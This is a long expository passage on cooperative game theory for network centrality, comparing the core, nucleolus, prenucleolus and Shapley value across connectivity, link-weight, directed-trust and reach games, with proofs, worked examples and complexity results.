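In any simple game in which the grand coalition wins, the core is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player, meaning a player who belongs to every winning coalition. The core then consists of all the ways to divide 1 among the veto players, and the nucleolus gives them equal shares. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) describes the result about the core as folklore.

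To prove this, take any allocation x in the core. Its payoffs add up to 1, and none is negative, because no player is worth less than 0 alone. If player i is not a veto player, some coalition S wins without i. Then x(S) is at least 1, so i gets 0. If there are no veto players, every player gets 0, which contradicts the total of 1, so the core is empty.

Conversely, if there are k ≥ 1 veto players, any division of 1 among them with no negative payoffs is in the core. Every winning coalition contains all the veto players, so it gets exactly 1, which is its worth. A losing coalition is worth 0 and gets at least that. Therefore no coalition has a negative excess.

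The nucleolus lies in the core, so it gives nothing to players without a veto. A coalition with only one of two veto players i and j loses, so swapping i and j leaves the game unchanged. Because the nucleolus is a single allocation, the swap leaves it unchanged too, and i and j get the same payoff. Each of the k veto players therefore gets 1/k.

As a centrality measure, then, the nucleolus gives every indispensable node the same positive score and every other node a score of zero.

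For some questions, it is right to give everything to the indispensable players. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) studies a simple game in which countries try to make a network of treaties coherent. The core gives the whole surplus to the indispensable countries, which tend to be those whose partners have no agreements with each other. The paper also considers Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining procedure, in which randomly chosen countries propose a division. If k countries are indispensable, each has a bargaining power of 1/k and the others have none. The nucleolus gives the same payoffs, although the bargaining procedure does not use excesses. The Shapley value spreads the gains more widely.

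### What is hard to compute

The veto players are easy to find. Adding servers to a winning coalition never makes it lose, so a player is a veto player exactly when all the other players together lose. An algorithm can remove each player in turn and search the remaining network for a broken connection. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the core can be computed in polynomial time, and so can the nucleolus whenever the core is non-empty.

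The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are much harder to compute. Bachrach and colleagues show that both are #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof for the Banzhaf index uses set covers. Given a collection of n sets, a cover is a selection of them that together contains every item. The proof builds a network with a player for each set, a primary server for each item, and a link between each item and every set that contains it. Links also join the set players to each other and to one extra player, a, which is the only neighbour of one more primary server. A coalition wins exactly when it includes a and its sets cover all the items. The Banzhaf index of a is therefore the number of covers divided by 2ⁿ, so a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to count covers.

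The nucleolus of the same game is very easy to compute because it does not require counting the covers, which is what makes the Banzhaf index hard to compute. Player a is a veto player, and if every item belongs to at least two sets, a is the only one. The nucleolus then gives 1 to a and 0 to everyone else.

This hardness matters less in practice because, as Bachrach and colleagues point out, random sampling can estimate both indices to any chosen accuracy in reasonable time.

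These payoffs are all easy to compute on a tree, which is a connected network without loops. Any two primary servers have only one route between them, so every player on such a route is essential, and a coalition wins exactly when it contains all the essential players. If there are m essential players, the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give each of them 1/m, and the Banzhaf index gives each 2¹⁻ᵐ. In the star, with two leaves as primary servers and the other two nodes as players, the centre gets 1 and the third leaf gets 0.

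Bachrach and colleagues argue that networks of Internet suppliers and customers are likely to be trees, because a company would not buy its own connection back through a chain of suppliers. I don't think this follows. A company can buy from two suppliers who both buy from a third, which creates a loop without any company buying back its own connection.

When there is no veto player, one has to turn to the least core, and the vertex connectivity game becomes computationally hard. The ε-core is the set of allocations in which no coalition falls short of its value by more than ε. Testing whether an allocation belongs to it is co-NP-complete, even when each of the n players gets 1/n. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every link of a graph. The nodes become players, a primary server is placed in the middle of each link, and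 all the players are joined to one backbone server. A coalition wins exactly when it touches every link of the original graph, so with equal payoffs the coalition that falls furthest short of its value is a smallest vertex cover.

The ellipsoid method must find this coalition to compute the least core, so the result rules out the standard approach for vertex connectivity games in general, unless P = NP. It does not prove that the nucleolus is hard to compute, and Bachrach and colleagues leave that question open.

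The difficulty disappears when there are only two primary servers. Aziz and Sørensen (2011), in *Path coalitional games*, observe that the worst-treated coalition is the route whose members get the least in total, which any shortest-path algorithm can find. Fang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games*, show that the nucleolus can also be computed in polynomial time.

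### Adding a backup relay

Suppose two primary servers communicate through a relay r and then through either p or q. A coalition wins if it contains r and at least one of p and q, as in the earlier game where player 1 needed player 2 or player 3. Since r is the only veto player, it gets everything in the core and the nucleolus. The Shapley value is again 2/3 for r and 1/6 each for p and q.

The nucleolus gives p and q the same score as a server with no links, even though the connection depends on p if q fails. The Shapley value shows this dependence, which an administrator looking for weak points would want to know about.

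We now add a second relay, r′, with the same links as r. A coalition wins if it contains at least one of r and r′ and at least one of p and q. There is no veto player, so the core is empty. The pairs {r, p} and {r′, q} can each win without the other, so a core allocation would have to give the whole reward to both pairs, which is impossible.

Aziz and Sørensen give a formula for the least core of such games. Let c be the size of the smallest set of players whose removal cuts every route. The winning coalition with the smallest payoff gets at most 1/c, so it falls short of its value by at least 1 − 1/c. Dividing 1 equally among the members of a smallest cut achieves this bound, and every other least-core allocation is a weighted average of such divisions. Here the smallest cuts are {r, r′} and {p, q}, so c = 2 and the least core is the line segment from (½, ½, 0, 0) to (0, 0, ½, ½), with the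 payoffs in the order r, r′, p, q. The nucleolus is the midpoint, ¼ each, because exchanging the two relays with p and q leaves the game unchanged. The Shapley value is also ¼ each for the same reason.

These payoffs can also be read as probabilities. Suppose an inspector can watch one server while an opponent chooses a route. The inspector's best strategies are exactly the least-core allocations. In this network, watching each server with probability ¼ catches the opponent half the time on every route with two servers. The nucleolus is thus one of the optimal inspection strategies, which is a more natural interpretation for a centrality measure than a share of a reward.

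### Blocking routes and spanning the network

In a path disruption game, the players try to block an intruder instead of keeping a connection open. Bachrach and Porat (2010), in *Path Disruption Games*, define a coalition as winning if removing its nodes disconnects a source from a target. Persien, Rey and Rothe (2016), in *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games*, show that the core is non-empty exactly when some node is a neighbour of both the source and the target. More generally, if the shortest path between them has ℓ links, the worst-off winning coalition in the least core receives (ℓ − 2)/(ℓ − 1) less than its value. Both this shortfall and a least-core allocation are easy to compute. Aziz and Sørensen disproved Bachrach and Porat's earlier claim that computing the least core was NP-hard.

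Non-empty cores seem to be uncommon in these games. Persien and colleagues simulated the games on scale-free networks, which have a few nodes with very many links. The probability of a non-empty core was about 60% when the exponent of the degree distribution was near 2 and fell towards zero as the exponent rose.

On the network with the single relay r, blocking gives a finer ranking than connecting. Either r alone or p and q together can block every route, so the least core gives ½ to r and ½ to p and q combined, which the prenucleolus splits equally into ¼ each. The nucleolus is still (1, 0, 0), because r can win alone and individual rationality therefore requires that r get the whole reward. This is another reason to prefer the prenucleolus for ranking nodes.

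In the spanning connectivity game, the players are the links, and a coalition wins if its links connect all the nodes. In *Wiretapping a hidden network*, Aziz, Lachish and colleagues (2009) show that the game's least core consists of the best strategies for a wiretapper who can tap one link, and that its nucleolus can be computed in polynomial time.

### Giving spare routes a value

The win-or-lose game has an empty core with two relays because a second route adds nothing to the value. Suppose instead that a coalition is worth the number of routes it can keep open with no player in more than one. With r, r′, p and q, the total is 2, since r can work with p while r′ works with q. Each of the four pairs that form a route is worth 1. In the core, {r, p} and {r′, q} must each get at least 1, and together they get 2, so each gets exactly 1. The same holds for {r, q} and {r′, p}. The core is therefore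 the line segment from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), and the nucleolus gives each player ½.

The core is now non-empty because the competing pairs no longer claim the same unit of value. *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games* shows that games of this type have a non-empty core exactly when a certain linear program has a whole-number optimum. Here the program chooses what fraction of the time each route runs, maximising total routing without any server working more than full-time. Two full-time routes achieve the maximum of 2, so the condition holds.

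Counting disjoint routes makes the division stable but does not change the ranking. Here, the core and the nucleolus of the new game are the least core and the nucleolus of the win-or-lose game multiplied by 2. Fang and colleagues prove that when the players are links, the nucleolus always scales by the number of disjoint routes in the full network. The same argument works for nodes. In the win-or-lose game, adding a player to a route with the smallest total payoff raises the excess by that player's payoff, and switching to a route with a larger total raises it by the difference. Up to scale, these amounts are the excesses of single players and routes in the game that counts disjoint routes, so both games lead to the same comparisons and the same ranking. With only one relay, the two games are identical, because every route passes through r.

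A value function based on the probability of success can change the ranking. Suppose each server works with probability w, independently of the others, and a coalition is worth the probability that its working servers connect the primary ones. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* shows that this, too, can turn an empty core into a non-empty one. In the network with two relays and w = ½, the total is 9/16. The equal split is in the core because it gives every pair 9/32, more than the ¼ that a route is worth, and every trio 27/64, more than its value of 3/8. By symmetry, the core is non-empty exactly when the equal split is in it, which requires w to be at most 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

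With the single relay r and w = 1/2, the pairs {r, p} and {r, q} are worth 1/4 each and all three players together are worth 3/8. The excesses of p and {r, q} add up to 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8, so the smaller one is largest when both are 1/16. The same applies to q and {r, p}. The nucleolus therefore gives 1/4 to r and 1/16 each to p and q, while a server with no links still gets 0. For general w, r gets w² and p and q get w²(1 − w)/2 each. The payoffs of p and q are positive as long as servers sometimes fail, and the nucleolus returns to (1, 0, 0) as w approaches 1.

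## Adding up the links inside a group: where the nucleolus equals weighted degree

In the connectivity games, a link mattered only as part of a route between primary servers. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied a game in which every link counts on its own. The players are the nodes of a network, each link {i, j} has a weight w(ij), and a coalition is worth the total weight of the links that have both ends in it:

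v(S) = Σ w(ij), where the sum runs over the links {i, j} with i and j in S.

This is the graph game whose complexity came up earlier, though "link-weight game" describes it better. In Deng and Papadimitriou's example, a group of cities must divide the income from the highways between them. A highway earns money for a coalition only if the coalition includes the cities at both ends, so a single city is worth nothing on its own.

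Deng and Papadimitriou wanted to judge division rules by how hard they are to compute, because they saw something unfair in a rule whose fairness takes a supercomputer to check. In this game, the prenucleolus is very easy to compute.

### Splitting every link in half

The weighted degree of a node is the total weight of its links. In the link-weight game, the Shapley value of a node is half its weighted degree. If the nodes join in random order, a link adds its weight to the total when its second end arrives. Each end comes second in half of the orders, so it is credited with half the link's weight on average. The Harsanyi dividend of a linked pair is the weight of its link, and all other coalitions have a dividend of 0.

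In a network with four nodes and the link weights w(ab) = 4, w(bc) = 2, w(ac) = 2 and w(cd) = 1, the total weight is 9. The weighted degrees of a, b, c and d are 6, 6, 5 and 1, and the Shapley value is (3, 3, 2.5, 0.5).

At this allocation, the excess of a coalition S is half the total weight of the links that leave S. Each link contributes half its weight to the payoff of the player at each end. A link inside S therefore adds its full weight to both the members' total payoff and v(S), so it has no effect on the excess. A link with only one end in S adds half its weight to the members' total payoff and nothing to v(S).

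Those are the same links that leave the complement of S, the coalition of all the other players. A coalition and its complement therefore always have the same excess. A division of the nodes into two groups is a cut, and the weight of the cut is the total weight of the links between the groups. The four-node network has seven cuts:

| Coalition | Complement | Weight of the cut | Excess of each |
|---|---|---|---|
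| {d} | {a, b, c} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {a, b} | {c, d} | 4 | 2 |
| {c} | {a, b, d} | 5 | 2.5 |
| {a} | {b, c, d} | 6 | 3 |
| {b} | {a, c, d} | 6 | 3 |
| {a, c} | {b, d} | 7 | 3.5 |
| {b, c} | {a, d} | 7 | 3.5 |

This allocation passes Kohlberg's test. At every level of excess, the coalitions to be checked come in pairs, each made up of a coalition and its complement. If there are m pairs and every coalition has weight 1/m, the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, because the player belongs to exactly one coalition in each pair. The collection is therefore balanced at every level, so the Shapley value is the prenucleolus.

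The same conclusion follows from considering one cut at a time. At any allocation, the excesses of S and its complement add up to v(N) minus the values of the two coalitions, which is the weight of the cut between them. The smaller excess is therefore largest when the two are equal, and giving each node half its weighted degree makes them equal for every cut at once.

If all the weights are nonnegative, the excesses are too. The allocation is therefore in the core, and it is the nucleolus as well as the prenucleolus.

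In the star, with a weight of 1 on each link, the centre gets 1.5 and each leaf gets 0.5. The nucleolus ranks the centre first, as a centrality measure should. But its ranking is the same as that of weighted degree, so it ignores whether a node connects others that would otherwise be separated. In the four-node network, c is the only connection between d and the rest, yet c ranks below a and b because the link between a and b is heavy. Rewarding c for connecting d requires a different value function, because the Shapley value and the nucleolus give the same result here.

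### Other divisions in the core

The core usually contains many other allocations. Deng and Papadimitriou give a quick test for whether an allocation x is in the core when no weight is negative. In their test, each link holds an amount of fluid equal to its weight and can send it to its two ends in any proportion, while node i can absorb at most xᵢ. The allocation is in the core exactly when the nodes can absorb all the fluid, which a standard maximum-flow algorithm can determine.

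The core therefore consists of all the ways to divide each link's weight between its two ends, with neither share negative. In the star, it contains both the allocation that gives all 3 to the centre and the one that gives 1 to each leaf and nothing to the centre. The nucleolus divides each link's weight equally between its ends.

Suppose the four players a, b, c and d divide their 9 equally and get 2.25 each. Node d can absorb 2.25 but has only one link, of weight 1, so at least 1.25 of its capacity goes unused and at most 7.75 of the 9 units can be placed. The missing 1.25 equals the shortfall of the coalition {a, b, c}, which is worth 8 but gets 6.75. The test therefore also identifies the worst-treated coalition.

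### Links with negative weight

A link can have a negative weight, for example if a highway costs more to maintain than it earns. The core may then be empty, but half the weighted degree is still both the Shapley value and the prenucleolus, because the proofs above do not depend on the signs of the weights.

Deng and Papadimitriou show that the core is non-empty exactly when no cut has negative weight. If a cut has negative weight, the excesses of its two sides add up to a negative number at every allocation, so at least one of them is negative and the core is empty. If no cut has negative weight, giving each player half its weighted degree leaves every coalition with an excess of at least 0. This allocation is therefore in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

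A negative link does not always empty the core. If w(ac) falls from 2 to −1 in the four-node network, the lightest cuts still weigh 1, and the allocation (1.5, 3, 1, 0.5) is in the core. If instead w(cd) falls from 1 to −1, the cut around d weighs −1. The other three players could earn 8 without d, but all four earn only 7, so the core is empty.

This second change also makes the nucleolus differ from the prenucleolus. The prenucleolus is still half the weighted degree, now (3, 3, 1.5, −0.5), which gives d less than the 0 it could get alone. The nucleolus must give d at least 0, and it is (2.75, 2.75, 1.5, 0). The half unit added to d's share comes equally from a and b. Deng and Papadimitriou state that the nucleolus always equals the Shapley value in this game, but their definition leaves out individual rationality, so with negative weights their theorem is about the prenucleolus. The nucleolus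 and prenucleolus are the same if no node has a negative weighted degree.

Finding out whether a network has a negative cut is hard. A network with n nodes has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 cuts, and the fast algorithms for finding the lightest one require non-negative weights. Reversing the sign of every weight turns the heaviest cut into the lightest, so an algorithm that could handle negative weights could also find heaviest cuts. Deciding whether a network has a cut heavier than some number K is the NP-complete problem MAX-CUT.

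Deng and Papadimitriou prove this by turning it into a question about negative cuts. They start with a network of n nodes whose non-negative weights add up to C, and reverse the sign of each weight. They then add two nodes, s and t, and join each of them to every original node with a link of weight C. They also join s to t with a link of weight K − nC.

If a cut leaves s and t on the same side, at least one original node is on the other side. The cut then contains links of weight C, which at least offset the reversed weights, so its total weight is not negative. If the cut separates s from t, each original node is separated from exactly one of them. These n links contribute nC, and the link between s and t brings the total to K. The reversed links subtract the weight of the corresponding cut in the original network, so the result is negative exactly when that weight exceeds K.

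For example, in a triangle with links of weight 1 and K = 1, C is 3 and the link between s and t weighs 1 − 9 = −8. If s and one corner are on one side, the links between the two sides total 9 − 8 − 2 = −1. The total is negative, so the triangle has a cut heavier than 1, namely the one around that corner, which weighs 2.

One pass through the links is enough to compute an allocation that makes the smallest excess as large as possible. But the value of that excess is half the weight of the lightest cut, and computing it is NP-hard.

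How hard the two core questions are depends on the loops in the network. In a tree, every link is a cut by itself, so the core is non-empty exactly when no link has negative weight. Greco and colleagues cite a result by Ieong and Shoham that both questions take polynomial time on networks of bounded treewidth, where treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree.

### How far the coincidence extends

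*On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value* (Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami, 2005) identifies a property that explains this result and extends it to more games. In the link-weight game, however the players other than i are divided into two groups, i's marginal contributions to the two groups add up to its weighted degree. The paper proves that if, in any game, each player i has a sum cᵢ that is the same for every such division, then the Shapley value and the prenucleolus both give i cᵢ/2.

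A game can keep the property without coming from link weights. One way to construct such a game is to add the same bonus to the values of a coalition and its complement. Suppose that in the four-node network {a, b} is worth 5 instead of 4, and {c, d} is worth 2 instead of 1. No link weights produce these values, because {a, b, c} is now worth less than its three pairs combined. Both solutions are still (3, 3, 2.5, 0.5).

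Kar and colleagues show that a simple game has the property only if a single player decides everything, either of two players can win alone, or two players can win only together. The connectivity game with a single relay fits none of these cases, and its two solutions differ. The property is sufficient but not necessary for the solutions to agree, since they also agree in the game with two relays, which lacks it.

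In a three-player game, the nucleolus equals the Shapley value exactly when, after subtracting what each player earns alone, either the three pairs are worth the same or the trio is worth the sum of its pairs. Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo (2017) give this result in *Coincidence of the Shapley value with other solutions satisfying covariance*, as do Dehez and Pacini (2025) in *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*. The three-player game used earlier, with pairs worth 8, 4 and 2 and a total of 12, meets neither condition. If the trio had earned 14, the sum of its pairs, both solutions would have been (6, 5, 3). Dehez and Pacini call the coincidence "a fragile property", since almost any small change to the values makes the two solutions differ.

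The equality can fail when links join three nodes. If such a link contributes its weight only to coalitions that contain all three of its nodes, the Shapley value gives each node a third of that weight. A coalition with exactly one of the three nodes then receives a third, and its complement receives two thirds, although the link adds nothing to the value of either. Their excesses are therefore no longer equal.

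Deng and Papadimitriou's counterexample has four players. A three-way link of weight 3 joins players 1, 2 and 3, and each of the other three trios has a link of weight 1. The Shapley value is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3, 1), which gives player 4 an excess of 1 and the other three together an excess of 2. The nucleolus equalises these excesses by giving every player 3/2, even though player 4 has a total link weight of 3 and the others have 5 each.

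Larger groups do not always cause this problem. *Clique games* (Trudeau and Vidal-Puga, 2020) considers players who belong to overlapping groups, or cliques. Each clique adds a fixed amount to a coalition's value for every clique member in the coalition beyond the first. If any two cliques share at most one player, and at most one chain of cliques connects players who have no clique in common, the nucleolus equals the Shapley value.

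For example, let a, b and c form one clique and c and d another, with each clique contributing 1 for every member after the first. The total is 3. Dividing each clique's contribution equally among its members gives (2/3, 2/3, 7/6, 1/2), and both solutions equal this allocation. The earlier reason does not apply here, because {a, b} has an excess of 1/3 and its complement {c, d} has an excess of 2/3. Instead, the coalitions with the smallest excess, 1/3, are {a, b}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, and they are balanced with weights of ½ each.

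A clique of two players is a link, so the link-weight game on a tree is also a clique game. The link-weight game on a ring of four nodes is not a clique game, because two chains connect opposite nodes, but the solutions still coincide by Deng and Papadimitriou's theorem. Clique games are mainly used to share the cost of a network that connects everyone to a source.

### When links have a direction

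*A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) studies a game in which, unlike in the link-weight game, the players at the two ends of a link have unequal claims to its weight. A link from i to j has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much i trusts j. A coalition is worth the total weight of the links inside it plus, for each member whom outsiders trust, the weight of the weakest link from an outsider to that member.

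The core of this game always contains exactly one allocation, which gives every node the total weight of its incoming links. The nucleolus is therefore the same allocation.

The coalition of all players except i earns the weight of every link among its members. It also earns the weight of every link from i to a member, because i's link to that member is the only one from outside and therefore the weakest. It misses only the links that point to i. A core allocation must give this coalition at least its value, so i can get at most the total weight of the links that point to i. These upper limits add up to v(N), so every player must get exactly their limit. This allocation is in the core because the links that point to the members of any coalition weigh at least as much as the coalition's value.

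The Shapley value can differ from the nucleolus. Suppose node 1 trusts node 3 with weight 0.2, node 2 trusts node 3 with weight 0.8, and there are no other links. Node 3 alone is worth 0.2, and any larger group that includes it is worth 1. The nucleolus gives 1 to node 3 and nothing to the others. The Shapley value gives 11/15 to node 3 and 2/15 to each of the others.

The nucleolus has a practical advantage here as a reputation score. A node's score depends only on the links that point to it, so changing whom it trusts cannot improve its score. Under the Shapley value, a node can sometimes gain this way. If node 1 raised its trust in node 3 from 0.2 to 1, its Shapley value would rise from 2/15 to 1/6, while its nucleolus payoff would stay at 0. *A Tractable Class* leaves open whether any rule can prevent such manipulation and keep the fairness properties of the Shapley value.

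## Counting reachable nodes and connected pairs: where the nucleolus ranks nobody

The link-weight game counts only the links inside a group, but someone who wants to spread news or stop an epidemic usually cares more about the people outside the group whom its members can reach. In 2008 Suri and Narahari proposed a game for this purpose, which we can call the reach game. A group's value is the number of nodes that are either in the group or neighbours of its members. Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, found a fast exact formula for this game's Shapley value. They also suggested the core and the nucleolus as other possible bases for a centrality measure, but neither gives a usable measure in the reach game.

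A node with d neighbours reaches d + 1 nodes, counting itself. In a network with n nodes and m links, the values of the single nodes add up to n + 2m, because each link is counted once at each end. The whole network reaches only n nodes, so if it has any links, no allocation can give every node at least what it is worth alone. The core is then empty and the nucleolus does not exist. In the star, the centre is worth 4 and each of the three leaves is worth 2, so the single nodes' values add up to 10, but the whole network is worth only 4.

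The prenucleolus does exist, and in the star it gives 2 to the centre and 2/3 to each leaf. The centre alone reaches all four nodes, and so do the three leaves together. The excesses of these two coalitions always add to 4 − 8 = −4, so the smaller excess is largest when both are −2, which happens when the centre gets 2.

Dropping individual rationality does not help on some networks, however. In a row of four nodes, the two end nodes together reach everyone, and so do the two middle nodes. By the same argument, each pair must get 2, so by symmetry every node gets 1, although the middle nodes have twice as many neighbours as the end nodes.

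### Passing to the dual game

The claims in the reach game are too large because several groups take full credit for the same nodes. The dual game removes this double counting by asking what the network would lose if a group left:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N ∖ S).

When a group S leaves in the reach game, the network loses exactly the nodes that nobody outside S can reach. The dual reach game therefore counts the nodes whose neighbourhood, including the node itself, lies entirely in S. In the star, the centre and one leaf are together worth 1, because the other leaves cannot reach that leaf. The centre and two leaves are together worth 2, and any group without the centre is worth 0.

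A game and its dual have the same Shapley value. When player i joins a coalition S in the dual game, the value rises by v(N ∖ S) − v(N ∖ (S ∪ {i})), which is i's marginal contribution in the original game to the other players outside S. If S is the set of players who arrive before i in one order, those other players arrive before i in the reverse order, so averaging over all orders gives the same result for both games.

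The core and the nucleolus can change when we take the dual of a game. The excess of S in the dual game is x(S) − v*(S) = v(N ∖ S) − x(N ∖ S), which is the negative of the excess of the complement in the original game. Taking the dual is therefore the same as treating v as a cost to be shared. The blocking and connecting games with a single relay are duals, which is why they had the same Shapley value but different prenucleoli.

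Tarkowski and colleagues give simple Harsanyi dividends for the dual reach game. Each node j adds one unit to the value of every coalition that contains j's whole neighbourhood. Since no dividend is negative, the game is convex, and its core consists of all the ways to divide each node's unit among the node and its neighbours. In the star, the core includes an allocation that gives all 4 units to the centre and another that gives the centre nothing.

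The Shapley value divides each unit equally. If dⱼ is the degree of node j, then

φᵢ = Σ 1/(1 + dⱼ), where the sum runs over i and its neighbours.

In the star, the centre gets 1/4 of its own unit and half of each leaf's, for a total of 1.75. A leaf gets half of its own unit and 1/4 of the centre's, which makes 0.75. Michalak and colleagues derive the formula from the original game. In a random order, node i brings node j within reach only if i comes before j and all of j's other neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(1 + dⱼ).

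The formula favours nodes whose neighbours have few other links. In an example from Michalak and colleagues, two nodes have degree 5, but one is the only neighbour of two other nodes and so has the higher Shapley value. Less desirably, a node's score can fall when it gains a link. An isolated node scores 1, since no other node can reach it. If it joins the star as a fourth leaf, its score falls to 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7, while the centre's rises from 1.75 to 2.2.

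### A test for the equal split

The nucleolus of the dual reach game follows from a short general argument. Suppose that v(N) is not negative, that every single player is worth 0, and that

v(S) ≤ (|S| − 1) · v(N)/n for every coalition S other than ∅ and N.

Then the nucleolus divides v(N) equally.

To prove this, let a be the equal share v(N)/n. Under the equal split, a coalition S receives |S|a and is worth at most (|S| − 1)a, so its excess is at least a. A single player is worth 0 and has an excess of exactly a, so the smallest excess is a. At any other allocation, some player gets less than a, and the coalition of just that player has an excess below a. The equal split is therefore the only allocation in the least core. It is individually rational because a is not negative, so it is the nucleolus as well as the prenucleolus.

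The condition means that groups earn little until they include nearly everyone. The Bonacich game on three nodes in a row also meets it. After we subtract the 1 that each node earns alone, the three nodes together earn 7 and the most valuable pair earns 2, less than 7/3.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Majority voting among three people fails it because a pair is worth 1, which exceeds the bound of 1/3, but the nucleolus is still an equal split because the game is symmetric.

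### Two games that pass on every connected network

In the dual reach game on any connected network with at least two nodes, a single node is worth 0 because it has a neighbour outside the coalition. The total is n, so the equal share is 1 and the test is v*(S) ≤ |S| − 1. Since the network is connected, at least one member of S has a neighbour outside S and does not count towards v*(S). So v*(S) is at most |S| − 1, the test holds, and the nucleolus gives every node 1.

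In this allocation every node keeps its own unit, as if the network had no links, so a hub with a thousand neighbours gets the same as a node with one. The same is true when a network has several separate pieces. Each piece is worth its number of nodes and receives exactly that much in the core, so the argument above applies within each piece. An isolated node therefore also gets one unit.

Under the second value function, a coalition is worth the number of ordered pairs of its members connected by a path within the coalition. A connected coalition of k nodes contains k(k − 1) such pairs. If a coalition is in several pieces, its worth is the sum of the pairs in each piece.

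A single node is again worth 0. On a connected network the total is n(n − 1), so the equal share is n − 1. A coalition S smaller than the whole network has at most n − 1 nodes, so its value, which is at most |S|(|S| − 1), is at most (|S| − 1)(n − 1), as the test requires. The nucleolus therefore gives every node n − 1, the number of other nodes it can reach in the whole network.

The Shapley value of the pairs game does depend on position. In a tree, only one path joins any two nodes, so each pair adds 2 to the value of exactly those coalitions that contain the whole path. If the path has k nodes, each gets 2/k. In the star, the centre gets 1 for each of its three links and 2/3 for each of the three pairs of leaves, a total of 5. A leaf gets 1 for its link and 2/3 for each of the two pairs it forms with other leaves, a total of 7/3.

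| Node in the star | Dual reach: nucleolus | Dual reach: Shapley value | Pairs: nucleolus | Pairs: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 5 |
| Each leaf | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 7/3 |

In a slightly larger tree, a, b and c form a row, and two more leaves, d and e, are attached to c. The Shapley value of the pairs game is 20/3 for c, 5 for b, 17/6 each for d and e, and 8/3 for a. The nucleolus discards all of these differences and gives each node 4.

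Tarkowski and colleagues use almost the same game to show why a central position is an advantage. In their example, a connected group of k nodes is worth k², and a disconnected group is worth the sum of the values of its connected pieces. Since k² = k(k − 1) + k, this is the pairs game plus 1 for each node, and its nucleolus gives n to every node of a connected network. They also describe a centrality by Gómez and colleagues (2003), which subtracts a node's Shapley value without the network from its Shapley value with it. If the nucleolus replaced the Shapley value, the difference would be zero for every node, because every node also gets n without the network.

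### Changes that restore a ranking

The link-weight game fails the test, which is why its nucleolus could rank the nodes. In the star with links of weight 1, the centre and one leaf are together worth 1, which is more than the bound of 3/4 for a pair.

In the star, the dual reach game only narrowly meets the bound. Suppose we count people instead of nodes, with two people at each leaf and one at the centre. The total is then 7, and the centre with one leaf is worth 2, which is above the bound of 7/4. For any leaf, the coalition of everyone else is worth 4, so its excess and the leaf's add up to 7 − 4 = 3. The smaller of the two is largest when both are 3/2, so the nucleolus gives each leaf 3/2 and the centre 5/2. The Shapley value gives a wider gap, with 13/4 for the centre and 5/4 for each leaf.

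The result also depends on whether a node reaches itself. Tarkowski and colleagues describe an older measure by van den Brink and Borm for networks of dominance, such as the results of a sports tournament. A group is worth the number of nodes that at least one of its members dominates, and no node dominates itself. The Shapley value divides one unit for each dominated node equally among the nodes that dominate it. In the star, if neighbours dominate each other, the centre receives the units of all three leaves and the leaves share the centre's unit, so the Shapley value is (3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the dual game, the centre alone is worth 3 and the leaves together are worth 1. These add up to the total of 4, so the nucleolus equals the Shapley value and ranks the centre first.

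Other variants also produce the tie. Michalak and colleagues study a game in which a group reaches every node within a fixed number of steps of its members. The game's dual passes the test on every connected network by the same argument, because a node's wider neighbourhood includes its direct neighbours.

They also study a threshold version, in which a node outside the group counts only if at least k of its neighbours are inside. This models people who adopt an idea only after several friends have done so. The Shapley value is

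φᵢ = min(1, k/(1 + dᵢ)) + Σ max(0, (dⱼ − k + 1)/(dⱼ(1 + dⱼ))),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. With k = 2, the star's centre gets 1/2 and each leaf gets 7/6, so the Shapley value puts the centre last. No leaf has two neighbours, so the centre can never win one over, while two leaves together can win over the centre. The core of the dual game contains only the allocation that gives 1 to each node, so the nucleolus again ranks nobody.

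A different division rule, the proper Shapley value, separates the nodes of the dual reach game much more sharply. It divides each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to their total payoffs. In *The VL control measure for symmetric networks*, Hendrickx, Borm and colleagues derive scores proportional to such a value from a search problem. A searcher divides one unit of resources among the nodes, and the chance of finding something hidden at a node equals the total resources at that node and its neighbours. A node's score is the amount it receives when the searcher maximises the product of these chances, which is the chance of clearing the whole network. In the star, the searcher puts everything at the centre, so the centre scores 1 and every other node scores 0.

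### Uses and speed of the Shapley versions

The main use of the reach game is to choose a small group of nodes that together reach as much of a network as possible. Tarkowski and colleagues report that Suri and Narahari tried it on a co-authorship network of 8,361 high-energy physicists. Choosing authors by Shapley value worked better than choosing those with the most co-authors.

Suri and Narahari estimated the Shapley value by sampling random orders. The formula requires only one pass through the nodes and links. Michalak and colleagues tested both methods on a power grid in the western United States with 4,940 nodes and 6,594 links. The formula took 0.43 milliseconds. Sampling took more than 200 milliseconds on average to reduce the largest error to 20%, and more than 2,000 to reduce it to 5%.

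The versions based on longer distances are slower because they need shortest paths between all the nodes. On the same grid, the exact method took about 13 seconds with a limit of two or three steps, and more than 12.5 of those seconds went to finding the paths. In another version, a node contributes less to a group's value the farther it is from the group. For that version, sampling needed more than 40 hours to get near a 50% error on a network of 16,705 astrophysicists. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) also gives polynomial-time algorithms for Shapley versions of closeness and betweenness.

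Recent tests confirm that the reach-based ranking is useful. Dharmawan counted how many top-ranked nodes it takes to reach half of a network:

| Network | Ranked by Shapley value | Ranked by degree |
|---|---|---|
| European roads | 134 | 233 |
| Facebook pages of TV shows | 134 | 286 |
| Citations among machine learning papers | 99 | 496 |

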